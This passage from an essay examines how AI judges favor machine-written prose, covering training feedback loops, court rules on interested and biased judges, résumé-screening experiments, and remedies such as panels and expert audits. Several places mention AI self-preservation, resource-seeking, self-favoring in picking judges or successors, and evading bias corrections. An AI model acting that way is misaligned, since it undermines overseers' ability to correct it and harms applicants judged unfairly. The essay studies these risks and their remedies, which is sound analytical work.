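4. The retrained model writes the next batch of answers. Developers may also build later judges from it or collect its text as training data.

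The effect of repeating this is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of answers in the favored style, and *p* the chance that the judge picks the favored style when it sees one answer of each kind. If training reproduces the winners exactly, the share in the next round is

*s*′ = *s* + *s*(1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1)

The figures below are invented. At the start, half the answers are in the favored style, and the judge picks that style 60% of the time. In the middle column, *p* stays at 60%. In the last column, each round's judge comes from the newly trained model and picks the style more often as it becomes more common (*p* = 0.5 + 0.2*s*).

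| Round of training | Favored style, judge's taste fixed | Favored style, judge's taste growing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 65% | 66% |
| 5 | 74% | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | 96% |

Nobody in this example wants the style to spread, and the judge gains nothing when it does. The style grows from half of all answers to nearly nine in ten even though the judge's bias stays the same. The spread is also easy to stop. If people made half of the comparisons and picked the other style 60% of the time, the two biases would cancel out and the style's share would stay at 50%.

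Real training is messier, but there is evidence for several of the steps. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and use its scores to train the main model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found biases toward the styles of particular language models, along with known problems such as length bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that trained models tended to prefer surface features such as wordiness (a correlation of +0.36), which people, if anything, slightly disliked (−0.12). *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that models trained to win an AI judge's approval can learn to persuade the judge without becoming more accurate.

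Training text can also shift a program's preferences. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied retrieval models, which find relevant passages for a search engine or chatbot. After training on a human-written collection, one model, Contriever, strongly favored human-written passages, scoring +96.4 on a scale where positive numbers indicate a preference for human text. After training on a machine-written version of the same collection, it scored −49.7. The study warns of a loop in which machine-written text fills the web, retrieval models train on it, and human writing becomes harder to find.

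Evidence about judges themselves is less alarming. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of small open models at each stage of post-training, both as writers and as judges of short stories. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured by an outside model, they became 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% less in the other. The same models hardly changed as judges. Each judge was asked which of two stories was better. On the best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, although the data could not rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

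This counts against the last column of the invented table, where the judge's taste grows with the style, but not against the middle column, where a constant taste is enough. The models also went through post-training only once, so a slow change over many generations would not show up.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, further trained two Llama models on answers from different sources, then had them compare summaries of 100 news articles. In the table, 0 means no preference and higher numbers mean a stronger preference.

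| Source of the extra training text | Small judge, own text over others' | Small judge, machine over human | Larger judge, own text over others' | Larger judge, machine over human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.258 | 0.558 | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| The judge's own model | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.179 | 0.613 |
| Several models of similar size | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.126 | 0.608 |
| People | −0.013 | −0.013 | 0.060 | 0.498 |

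The numbers in the second row are all lower than those in the first, though barely so for the larger judge's preference for machine text. This is evidence against the idea that exposure to machine prose steadily strengthens a judge's liking for it. Training on human text reduced both preferences most, which suggests that developers can counter the loop by choosing what to train on. But the small judge may not have improved as much as its scores suggest. After training on human text, it picked each source's summaries about half the time, so it may have stopped telling good summaries from bad ones. The larger judge, which is closer to what a foundation would use, kept most of its preference for machine text. Part of that preference may be deserved, because the scores don't subtract what human readers would have preferred.

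Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on criteria that a computer can check. They warn that it could distort model development, especially where models help to improve their successors. This feedback loop is a real risk, but there is better evidence that it would spread a style than that it would keep strengthening the preference for that style.

### Whether copying gives the judge an interest

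One mark of class interest is that members choose successors who will continue the favoritism. A training loop could have the same result. This raises the question of whether a trait that leads to its own copying gives its bearer a stake.

Biologists have argued over a similar question about genes. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) calls a gene selfish if its effects tend to spread copies of it at the expense of rival versions. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in 1979 that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied that he had defined the word by effects and never meant that genes have motives. In his sense, a preference for chatbot prose that spreads through training is selfish too. That sense has little to do with the self-interest people fear in an official, which is a response to what the official stands to gain.

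A trait can also spread while harming whoever carries it. Some house mice, for example, carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which a male with one copy passes to far more than half of his offspring. It spreads even though mice that inherit two copies often die before birth or, if male, are sterile. Likewise, a preference could become common among AI judges while making each judge less accurate and more likely to be replaced.

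Some philosophers do connect selection with interests. Some argue that trees have a good of their own because natural selection shaped their parts to serve it. John Basl argues in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) that artifacts would then have a good of their own too, and he rejects the view partly for that reason. Anyone who accepts it for trees would have to consider whether a model with a long history of selection also has a good of its own. Feinberg would deny that either does, because neither the tree nor the model's preference involves a desire.

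The objection is stronger as a prediction. Evolution produced animals that want food and fear injury, because creatures with those drives left more descendants. Dan Hendrycks raised the parallel worry about AI early, arguing in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between militaries would favor systems that deceive people and gain power. On this view, a harmless taste in prose is less worrying than what selection might favor later. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that methods which reward good answers can also amplify habits the raters never asked for, including self-preservation and seeking resources, if those habits occur mostly in the better answers. The researchers built that link into their models on purpose, so the result shows what selection could do with such a habit, not how often one arises.

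Developers can reply that they are more like breeders than like natural selection, because they choose which models to keep and can discard one that resists correction. This is a good answer as long as the people choosing can see the trait. If they rely on a biased judge to pick the models, they are partly selecting for whatever the judge likes.

### The cost of writing without a chatbot

The preference can do lasting harm even if it never spreads or grows. Laurito and colleagues argue that if companies and institutions use AI to sort large numbers of proposals, people will have to buy writing help from a leading model to get a fair hearing. They call the price a "gate tax." People who cannot afford it lose opportunities, and the rest spend money only to avoid a judge's mistake. In their experiments, the judges favored GPT-4's text over human text more strongly than they favored GPT-3.5's,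 so a cheaper chatbot might offer less protection.

The paper leaves open which features of human prose count against it with the judges. They may partly be signs of a writer's class or nationality, which machine prose lacks. If so, the tax would fall hardest on people who already face discrimination and are least able to pay.

In their more speculative scenario, only AI agents and the firms that own the best models could use those models, so other people could not pay for access. Agents might then come to deal mainly with other agents, and people would lose customers and partners however well they wrote.

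One decision can also affect the next. Suppose that both river projects apply to the foundation again a year later, with equally sound plans. The man now has a completed project to show, and the published criteria award up to five points for experience, so even a perfectly fair judge would give him the higher score. Correcting the judge's taste in prose after the first year would therefore not restore the woman's chances. Laurito and colleagues describe this as one of three ways in which disadvantage accumulates. In this one, differences that bias created become accurate grounds for treating people differently. In the other two, lost income leaves people with less capital, and agents that prefer to deal with similar agents can form networks that outsiders struggle to enter.

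The economist Gary Becker gave a classic reason to doubt that such a bias would last. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice has to pay more for worse ones, so under perfect competition unprejudiced rivals should gradually take the business. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge the argument but cite later models in which discrimination persists because markets have frictions or employers reason imperfectly. Becker's argument fits a grant program badly, since a foundation that funds the weaker river project doesn't go bankrupt. It also depends on there being an unbiased competitor, and all five models that Laurito and colleagues tested showed the same preference on product descriptions.

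Indifferent judges might still maintain a caste, a group whose members are born or forced into a low rank and cannot leave it. Suppose a school admits pupils through a machine-marked entrance exam that includes a compulsory Latin paper. The machine has no view about who should attend, but families who can afford Latin lessons still get most of the places, which gives them a reason to defend the exam. The exam can maintain a ranking without any hostility in the marking because these families have an interest in keeping it, even though the machine does not. With AI judges, the beneficiaries would be chatbot companies and the applicants with good access to their products.

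The gate tax alone does not amount to a caste, because a person can leave the disfavored group by opening a chatbot, and prices may fall until nearly everyone can afford one. If access were closed, the result would be much closer to a caste. Both scenarios are predictions about the effect of many successive choices, since Laurito and colleagues' experiments measured only single ones. The judge's indifference is still an advantage when someone tries to undo the harm. If the school drops Latin, it might face a campaign from parents, but it will meet no resistance from the marking machine. Bentham's reformers had to overcome the judges as well as the system's clients.

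### What would give an AI guardian a stake of its own

Even if all of these objections are right, the judge itself gains nothing. That could change, as it did for the Janissaries, who acquired families and trades after entering service. To have an interest by Feinberg's definition, an AI guardian would need something that its decisions could help or harm, and three things could provide that.

The most basic is a goal that outlasts the decision, such as a project lasting months. Some current agents have such goals in the functional sense. Their operators usually assign the goals and can delete the files that preserve them, so the goals' persistence depends on the operators.

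Control over resources would give the agent something to lose. Operators already let agents spend money and use computing time, although the money legally belongs to a person or company. Ownership may matter less than control. Djilas argued that Yugoslav officials became an owning class by controlling property that was never formally theirs. An agent that can direct a budget toward its own project has a use for a larger budget, regardless of who owns the money.

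The agent might also influence its successors, but influence alone would not give it a stake in them. AI judges already have some of this influence, since their preferences help train later models, and the Claude model in Anthropic's coding product repeatedly appointed Claude as judge. A retiring examiner who writes next year's exam also has influence, but she has a stake only if she cares how next year goes or will still be affected by it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way more readily to a newer Gemini than to a Claude model, which hints at something like concern for successors, though a learned association with the name would also explain it.

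These conditions could raise *g*, the judge's gain in the earlier equation, without determining *k*, its responsiveness to that gain. An organization would therefore have to measure *k* again whenever it gave the judge something new to protect.

People decide whether to create these conditions, and a grant judge can do its job without a memory of past rounds, a budget or a part in training the next judge. But each of these has an ordinary use. Memory would help the judge treat similar applications alike from year to year. A budget would let it pay out grants without waiting for staff, and using its past verdicts to train a replacement would save money on human raters. A foundation could adopt all three for these reasons and give its judge an interest in the outcome without deciding to.

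## How courts treat interested judges and biased judges

English and American courts treat a judge who has an interest in a case more strictly than one who may only favor one side. Their reasons apply only partly to an AI judge.

### The own-cause maxim

An old legal maxim holds that no one may be a judge in their own cause. Chief Justice Edward Coke famously applied it in Dr Bonham's Case (1610). London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practicing medicine without its license, and it kept half of such fines. Coke objected that the College's officers were acting as both judges and parties in the same dispute.

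James Madison used the maxim in *Federalist 10* (1787). The London Review of Books' *When should a judge not be a judge* identifies that essay as the source of a line American judges still quote, which says that a man's interest would "certainly bias his judgment" and might well corrupt his integrity. Madison argued that the maxim applies even more strongly to groups. Creditors and debtors both sit in the legislature that makes the law on debts, so the parties to the dispute are also its judges. He thought taxes offered the greatest temptation, because a majority saves every shilling it makes the minority pay.

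Madison's "faction" covers more than class interest, because its members may share a passion instead. He observed that people will fight over "frivolous and fanciful distinctions" when they have nothing more serious to divide them. Tajfel's schoolboys, who favored their own group when the groups were supposedly based on taste in painters, support this observation. Madison did not expect anyone to remove the causes of faction, but he hoped that a large republic would contain so many factions that none could easily dominate.

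### Judges with an interest

In the leading English case, a canal company won an order against a landowner, William Dimes, in a dispute over strips of land under the canal. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld the order on appeal, but the House of Lords set his ruling aside in 1852. He owned shares in the company worth several thousand pounds, according to *William Dimes, Appellant*, the report of the Lords' decision. Lord Campbell, in a speech quoted in *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham in the least. He still thought the maxim that no one should judge his own cause should be "held sacred," so that lower tribunals would learn to avoid even the appearance of such an influence.

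Under the rule lawyers call automatic disqualification, once someone shows that the judge has a relevant interest, the court does not ask whether it made any difference. According to Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd*, English courts now identify such an interest by asking whether the outcome of the case could realistically and directly affect that interest.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court made a similar rule part of the constitutional right to due process. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor cases from anywhere in their county. The mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people in a county of more than half a million, convicted Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in court costs for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal, which added about $100 a month to his salary. The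 village also kept a share of the fines, and the mayor had told residents that he would run the court if the village needed the money.

The Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12, but held that a procedure is unfair if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge." Ohio argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine, but the Court held that he had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. It left disqualification for kinship, personal bias and remote interests mostly to legislatures.

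### Judges who may be biased

English courts use a separate test, apparent bias, for a judge who has no such interest but may still favor a side. The House of Lords settled the test's wording in *Porter v Magill* (2001). The auditor John Magill was investigating whether leaders of Westminster City Council had misused sales of public housing to win votes. He announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, with a security guard apparently protecting the files on his desk.

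Lord Hope held that a court should ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. He concluded that this observer would think Magill had sought publicity, which was an error of judgment but not bias. Lord Hope gave no weight to Magill's lengthy assurances that he was impartial. The Albanian avatar's statement that it has no personal ambition should also be given no weight.

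A judge can fail this test without having anything to gain. *Lawal v Northern Spirit* (2003) concerned an employment tribunal whose lay members sometimes heard arguments from barristers who had previously sat beside them as judges. The House of Lords held that an observer might think a lay member could subconsciously favor such a barrister, the Law Gazette reports. Models that protect AI and human colleagues alike would raise the same concern.

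One of the appeals that the Court of Appeal decided together in *Locabail* (1999) comes even closer to the foundation's problem. A part-time judge had awarded damages to an injured claimant, and the losing side then found articles in which he strongly criticized insurers and the defendants they backed. The court ordered a new trial because he might unconsciously have leaned toward the claimant. He had no money at stake and no connection to her, so any bias would have been toward injured claimants in general.

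### Cases between interest and bias

Several later cases involved judges who gained no money personally but had more than a mere leaning.

In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), another Ohio mayor fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offenses. All the money went to the village, where fines and fees from the mayor's court supplied 37% to 51% of annual revenue from 1964 to 1968. The U.S. Supreme Court held that responsibility for the village's finances could tempt the mayor as personal profit had in *Tumey*. It distinguished *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), in which the mayor had only one of five votes on a city commission and a city manager shared the executive work. Justice White dissented, objecting that Monroeville's mayor had no direct financial stake and that the Court should not assume mayors would break their oaths.

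Ohio also pointed out that the driver could have a completely new trial in a higher court. The majority answered that he was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. The House of Lords was more forgiving in *Porter*, where a court had already reheard the auditor's whole case.

In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a state board of optometrists could judge its members' competitors. The Alabama Optometric Association had accused optometrists employed by Lee Optical of unprofessional conduct because they worked for a company. Every board member belonged to the association and practiced privately. Company employees made up half of Alabama's optometrists, so board members could expect new customers if those employees were banned. The Court agreed with the lower court that this financial interest disqualified the board, although it sent the case back for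 reconsideration on another point.

*Gibson* comes closest to treating class interest as a legal wrong, but *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979) shows its limits. A Texas optometrist challenged the makeup of his state's board when he faced no charges before it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his right to a fair disciplinary hearing did not give him a case against the board's composition.

*Pinochet (No 2)* (1999) extended automatic disqualification beyond financial interests. In November 1998 the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from arrest. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against him. Lord Hoffmann, who voted with the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and Pinochet's lawyers learned of this only after the ruling. Nobody claimed that Hoffmann was actually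 biased.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) reasoned that when a case concerns a cause instead of money, a judge who helps promote that cause alongside one of the parties is judging his own case. Lord Goff added that Hoffmann's position in the organization was enough to disqualify him, whatever his personal views about Pinochet. The House set aside its earlier ruling and ordered a new hearing, but stressed that judges who do charity work could normally sit in cases involving charities.

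In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a West Virginia judge, Brent Benjamin, should have withdrawn from a case because the probability of actual bias was too high. A jury in the state had awarded $50 million against Massey, a coal company. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million, according to FIRE's *Caperton v. Massey*, to help Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court. Benjamin refused to step aside, and the court overturned the award. The U.S. Supreme Court majority did not question his claim to be unbiased, as the UNC School of Government observes. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought "probability of bias" too vague to apply and listed 40 questions that the standard left open.

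### Classifying an AI judge

These rules bind courts and public bodies, so a private foundation could ignore them. But asking how they would apply to its AI judge helps show what kind of problem the judge has.

The judge in the river case has no interest like Cottenham's or the Ohio mayor's, because it owns no shares and receives no fee when a chatbot-written application wins. An AI system that advises on its own replacement, as in the experiments by Migliarini and colleagues, is more like an official deciding whether to abolish his own post. No court would let the official make that decision, even without evidence that he would decide selfishly. An organization could likewise have someone else decide whether to replace the AI system, without first settling whether a model gains from remaining in service.

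If the foundation asked its judge which company's AI to buy, the judge's developer would have the clearest interest in the decision. The developer could not fairly choose between its own product and a rival's, and *Ward* suggests that it should not matter whether the money goes to the decision-maker or to an organization whose interests the decision-maker serves. But the mayor in *Ward* knew about the village budget and had to answer for it, while a model may favor its maker only because of its training data.

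*Dimes* gives a reason to attribute the developer's interest to the model anyway. The Vice-Chancellor, a lower judge, had made the original order, and Dimes's side argued that Lord Chancellor Cottenham's shares tainted that order too. The House of Lords disagreed because the Vice-Chancellor, though subordinate to the Lord Chancellor, did not depend on him. A model, by contrast, depends on its developer for every disposition the developer chose to train into it.

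The developer's interest is much weaker when the choice is between an application written by a chatbot and one written by a person. A single grant would bring the developer few subscriptions, so a court would probably call the interest remote, as the Supreme Court did in *Dugan*. If AI judges screened most applications everywhere, the industry could gain customers from their combined verdicts, somewhat as Alabama's private optometrists stood to gain from the ban. The companies would then resemble the optometrists in *Gibson*, but the models still would not, because they have no customers of their own.

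*Pinochet* would cover an AI judge only if promoting AI were part of its role. If an operator instructed the judge to promote a company's tools, Goff's reasoning would disqualify it without any inquiry into the model's actual preferences. A preference for chatbot prose is not a cause in this sense. *Caperton* would apply more naturally to the people around the judge. If a chatbot company donated the judging software while a project it sponsored was awaiting a decision, the foundation would have reason to refuse the gift even if tests found no bias toward the company.

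Apparent bias is the closest category for the two extra points in the river case. An informed observer who knew Laurito's experimental results could reasonably see a real possibility that the judge would favor the chatbot-written plan for reasons other than merit. The example of the *Locabail* judge shows that such a bias need not involve the individual applicant.

An AI judge's preference can be hard to classify because two descriptions of it can both be accurate. If the AI "prefers tidy prose," it resembles a human judge who likes short arguments, and courts do not normally treat such habits as bias. If it "prefers applicants who used chatbots," it resembles the judge who wrote against insurers. Both descriptions can be true because chatbots produce most of the prose in question. Bias is clearer when a label saying who made the work changes the verdict, since the judge is then responding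 to the maker. Haverals and Martin's results suggest that on literary work, the person with grounds to complain about this kind of bias would often be the one who used AI.

A uniform taste in prose may therefore fit neither category. Discrimination law is a closer model for its effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer could not use tests that disproportionately excluded Black applicants unless the tests measured ability to do the job, even if the employer meant no harm. But the law does not protect people merely because they write without AI. The woman with the river project could rely on such a rule only if the judge's taste also disadvantaged people of her race, sex or national origin.

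### The rule of necessity

When a judge is disqualified, another one normally hears the case. If no other judge exists, the rule of necessity lets an interested judge sit, because otherwise there would be no hearing. Judges have traced the rule to a 1430 case in which the Chancellor of Oxford University was allowed to judge a dispute to which he was a party. The best-known modern example is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over pay raises that Congress had canceled. Every federal judge had a similar interest, so the Supreme Court decided the case and ruled partly in the judges' favor.

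A foundation might make the same argument for AI. If the models available to it all favor machine-written text, replacing one with another would not give the woman with the river project a judge without that bias. But necessity applies only when nobody else can decide, and people can still read grant applications. In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Ohio had other judges who took no share of the fines. Ohio's lawyers had also argued that local courts could afford to pay their judges only with fees from convicted defendants. The Court did not accept this excuse, and the low cost of AI judges does not excuse a foundation either.

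The argument from necessity would be stronger if there were too many applications for people to read, or if human readers turned out to have worse biases. Even then, necessity would justify using the AI judge without making its verdicts fair, and it would be a poor reason to give the judge more work than the shortage of human readers required. In *Dimes*, an appeal could go ahead only after the Lord Chancellor, Cottenham, had enrolled the order, and the House of Lords accepted his enrollment despite his shares. The Court in *Ward* similarly left open whether a mayor could accept guilty pleas. An AI judge could check that applications are complete on the same principle, since that task leaves little room for taste.

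Madison's remedy would also fail if the AI judges all favored AI. He relied on factions to check one another because they wanted different things. Adding more AI judges would provide that check only if their preferences differed.

### Limits of the comparison

Courts use automatic disqualification because circumstances are easier to establish than motives, a problem Thompson also saw in medicine. The New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), summarizing the immigration appeal *Helow*, explains that a court may consider a judge's statement about what she knew but cannot have anyone cross-examine her on it. Researchers can test an AI judge far more thoroughly, so an organization with good measurements has less need to presume bias from circumstances.

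The rules also exist to protect public confidence, which accurate verdicts alone may not secure. Kastenberg argues that *Tumey* was part of Chief Justice Taft's effort to ensure the public trusted judges at every level. Lord Nolan wrote in *Pinochet* that the appearance of impartiality is as important as the reality. Appearances could mislead people into distrusting a well-tested AI judge because it is a machine, or trusting a biased one because it has no visible motive. The observer in *Porter* is supposed to be informed, but few applicants know anything about a model's measured preferences.

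This ignorance also limits when consent is valid. A party can waive an objection to a judge, and a foundation might likewise ask every applicant to accept AI scoring. Browne-Wilkinson held that a waiver counts only if given freely and with full knowledge of the facts. Ticking a box would not meet that standard if the applicant had nowhere else to apply and did not know that the AI judge favored chatbot prose.

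Recusal law assumes that a judge can recognize a connection and withdraw from the case it affects. Hoffmann could have stepped aside from Pinochet's appeal and gone on hearing others. An AI judge that withdrew from one case would still have the same taste in prose in the next. The mayor in *Ward* had a similar problem, because his conflict came from his office and affected every contested fine. Ohio pointed to a statute that let defendants object to a prejudiced judge, but the Court doubted that the statute covered such a general complaint. It added that if defendants had to show special prejudice in each case, the statute would demand too much of them. An applicant would face the same obstacle if she had to prove that she lost a particular grant because of the AI judge's taste.

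## Trusting AI judges, allocators and arbiters

An AI that judges work, allocates money or places, or arbitrates disputes cannot withdraw from every case that its taste in prose affects, so an organization that uses one has to correct the bias or limit the harm it can do. Whether the AI has a stake in the outcome matters in practice, because a bias without a stake should not shift in response to correction, while an AI with a stake may look for a way around it.

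### A hiring experiment

Screening résumés involves both judging and allocation, because the screener compares applicants and has a limited number of interviews to give. Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before chatbots were widely used. Nine language models each read the résumés with the opening summaries removed and wrote new summaries of 32 to 84 words. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's, seeing only the texts without authors' names. Both summaries described the same candidate, so a better work history could not explain the choice.

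Xu and colleagues defined bias as the percentage of pairs in which a judge chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the human's. In six of the nine models, the bias was 93 to 98 points. The models may have written better summaries, so they adjusted for features that software can measure, such as length, tone and how closely a summary matched the rest of the résumé. This reduced the bias to 67 to 82 points. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, slightly preferred the human summaries.

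Software can miss much of what makes a summary good, so the researchers also had 18 people compare some of the pairs. The three judges they checked this way kept choosing their own summaries even where people thought the human-written one was better. Only three people assessed each kind of comparison, so this is a weak check on the exact size of the bias.

Most of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference is probably the shared preference for machine-written text that Żatuchin found. The adjusted bias was much smaller when the judges compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own by 12 to 16 points, Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. A job seeker might therefore have gained nearly as much from using a rival company's chatbot, although no judge in the experiment compared a rival's summary with a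 person's.

The researchers then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run, a judge saw two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary the judge had written, and picked four of the ten for interview. A fair judge would pick two of each kind on average. Xu and colleagues report that candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. These figures are the machine-written share of the shortlist minus the human-written share, so they understate the relative advantage. At a gap of 60 points, machine-written versions took 80% of the places, four times as many as the human-written ones. At 23 points, they took about 1.6 times as many.

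In the simulation, applicants compete with copies of themselves, so it probably overstates the effect on an ordinary pool. Real applicants differ in experience, and those differences would decide many places regardless of what the judge thought of the summaries.

### Whether the bias stays put

The same judges favored machine-written résumés most in sales and accounting and least in agriculture and the automobile trade. A correction based on sales résumés would therefore be too large for farm jobs. A bias can vary with the material even when the judge has no stake in the outcome. Calling such a bias stable means only that it does not react to being corrected. Yang and colleagues add that judges can change as developers release new versions, and advise users to keep measuring the bias.

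Testing how a judge reacts to having its bias corrected is harder. Xu and colleagues told three AI judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and the bias fell in all three without disappearing. The remaining bias is not evidence of evasion, because a judge that prefers a certain style of prose would still prefer it after being told to ignore authorship. The judges also had only one decision to make, so they had no other way to act on the bias.

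A foundation could run a better test by giving its judge several ways to help an applicant. It might ask for a score, a recommended grant size and a comment for the board, and measure the bias toward applicants who used chatbots in each. It would then correct the scores and tell the judge so. If those applicants lost their two extra points and nothing else changed, the bias would not have shifted to the grant sizes or comments. Something would be compensating for the lost points if the judge began recommending larger grants for them. The foundation would also need a control, such as announcing a correction for the length of project titles.

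The Yugoslav officials Djilas described abolished most private ownership, then gained the privileges of an owning class anyway. They give reason to expect that a group with an interest will find another way to serve it when one way is blocked. Claude tends to appoint Claude as a judge but grades rivals' code fairly. This is weaker evidence of such evasion, because nobody had blocked biased grading before the bias in appointments appeared.

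### Reducing a judge's lean

Hiding authors' names is the easiest remedy, and it prevents attribution bias such as the 34-point effect of labels in the Queneau experiment. But the judges in the hiring experiment were biased even without labels. Blinding would protect an applicant who admits to using a chatbot, but not the woman whose river application lost on style.

Rewriting every entry in one style addresses more of her problem. In *Beyond the Surface*, this reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A second experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests it might also reduce the preference for machine text. They had models polish the human summaries while keeping the facts, instead of writing new ones. The six models with the strongest bias still favored the polished version over the original, by 47 to 69 points after adjustment. If a light edit accounts for that much of the advantage, a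 foundation could apply the same edit to every entry. Applicants would have to approve the result, since an edit can introduce errors. The foundation could also no longer award points for clear writing.

Xu and colleagues measured two other remedies. In one, they told the judge to ignore authorship. In the other, the judge voted on a panel with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, that had little bias of their own. The table gives the adjusted bias in points.

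| Judge | No remedy | Told to ignore authorship | Voting with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

A short calculation explains why the panel worked and when one would fail. Suppose three judges compare two applications of equal merit, and each independently picks the chatbot-written one with probability 0.7. The chance that at least two of them pick it is

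0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

so the panel leans further than any of its members. Now suppose only one judge leans, and the other two pick each application half the time. The chatbot-written application wins if the leaning judge picks it and at least one colleague agrees, or if both colleagues pick it without him:

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

| Panel | Chance that the majority picks the chatbot's text |
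|---|---|
| One leaning judge alone | 0.70 |
| One leaning judge, two neutral | 0.60 |
| Two leaning judges, one neutral | 0.70 |
| Three leaning judges | 0.784 |
| Five leaning judges | 0.837 |

Two neutral colleagues halve a bias, from 20 percentage points above an even chance to 10. The panels in the hiring experiment reduced bias slightly more than that, but their adjusted figures are not simple choice rates and need not match the calculation exactly.

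A panel therefore reduces a bias that only one judge has but amplifies a bias that its judges share. If two applicants used different companies' chatbots, a panel of models from several companies would reduce the advantage of an applicant whose chatbot matched one of the judges. But all three judges would still share the preference for machine text that disadvantages the woman who wrote unaided. If they tended to favor machine text in the same pairs, her rival's chance would be closer to 0.70 than to 0.784, which is still no better for her than a single judge. Adding one neutral human reader to two AI judges would lower her rival's chance only to 0.70.

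Judges need to be accurate as well as neutral. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two answers when the difference in quality was large, and Llama 3.2 3B did so only 51% of the time. A model that is nearly guessing will look unbiased, but adding it to a panel dilutes the other judges' skill as much as their bias. If one judge finds the better application 90% of the time, adding two that guess at random reduces the panel's success rate to 70% under majority vote.

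Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and identified three "Objective Judges," which could usually recognize the better answer and showed little bias for or against their own. One was a version of DeepSeek-V3, the model that favored its own résumé summaries over human ones by 72 points. A judge that is fair between models can still be unfair to people, so a foundation should test the comparison its applicants will face.

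Using an AI judge from a company whose chatbot no applicant used removes any advantage from the judge favoring its own model's output, and much of the concern about the developer's stake, but it doesn't remove the tastes that AI models share.

Another remedy is to make the judge decide one criterion at a time. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. This makes it harder for one attractive feature to sway the overall verdict. In four models with a strong bias toward their own answers, it reduced the bias by 31.5% on average without noticeably harming their ability to recognize better answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three averaged a much smaller reduction. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes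 made the bias slightly worse, although reasoning had weakened the effect of group labels in other experiments.

Finally, an organization can check its judge against expert readers. The experts compare a sample of paired applications without knowing who or what wrote them, and the judge compares the same pairs. The judge's lean is its rate of choosing chatbot-written text minus the experts' rate. With 100 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large lean. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 400 pairs.

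Subtracting the lean is awkward because the foundation must know who used a chatbot. Applicants who admitted it would lose points, so many would hide it. It is safer to use the measurement to decide which applications people should read. If the judge's bonus in the river case is never more than two points and the cutoff is 81, it can change results only among applications that score between 79 and 83. People could read those and leave the rest to the judge. This works only if the bonus is fixed, since a judge with a stake in the outcome could give a favored applicant ten extra points and push the score above the range that people check.

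### Why a fixed bias can still be worse

Suppose the woman with the river project applies to ten foundations, and each time the last grant will go either to her or to an equally good applicant who used a chatbot. If the foundations have ten independent judges who each favor the chatbot's text with probability 0.7, her chance of losing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten use the same model, and it reacts to her prose the same way each time, that chance is 70%. She can expect three grants on average in either case, but using one model everywhere concentrates the losses on the same people, whom every foundation then rejects. Real cases would fall between the two, because her rivals' applications would differ.

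If an AI judge favors its own company's chatbot, every rival company would gain by publishing the evidence. No chatbot company gains by exposing a judge's favoritism toward AI in general, because that bias helps all of them sell subscriptions. The people who lose by it are scattered and seldom know why they lost. Official audits are also unlikely to find it because, as Xu and colleagues point out, work on fair hiring software mostly looks for differences by race, sex and other protected traits.

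A fixed bias is also easy to exploit, because anyone who can try out different wordings can learn what the judge likes.

### Allocating grants and public contracts

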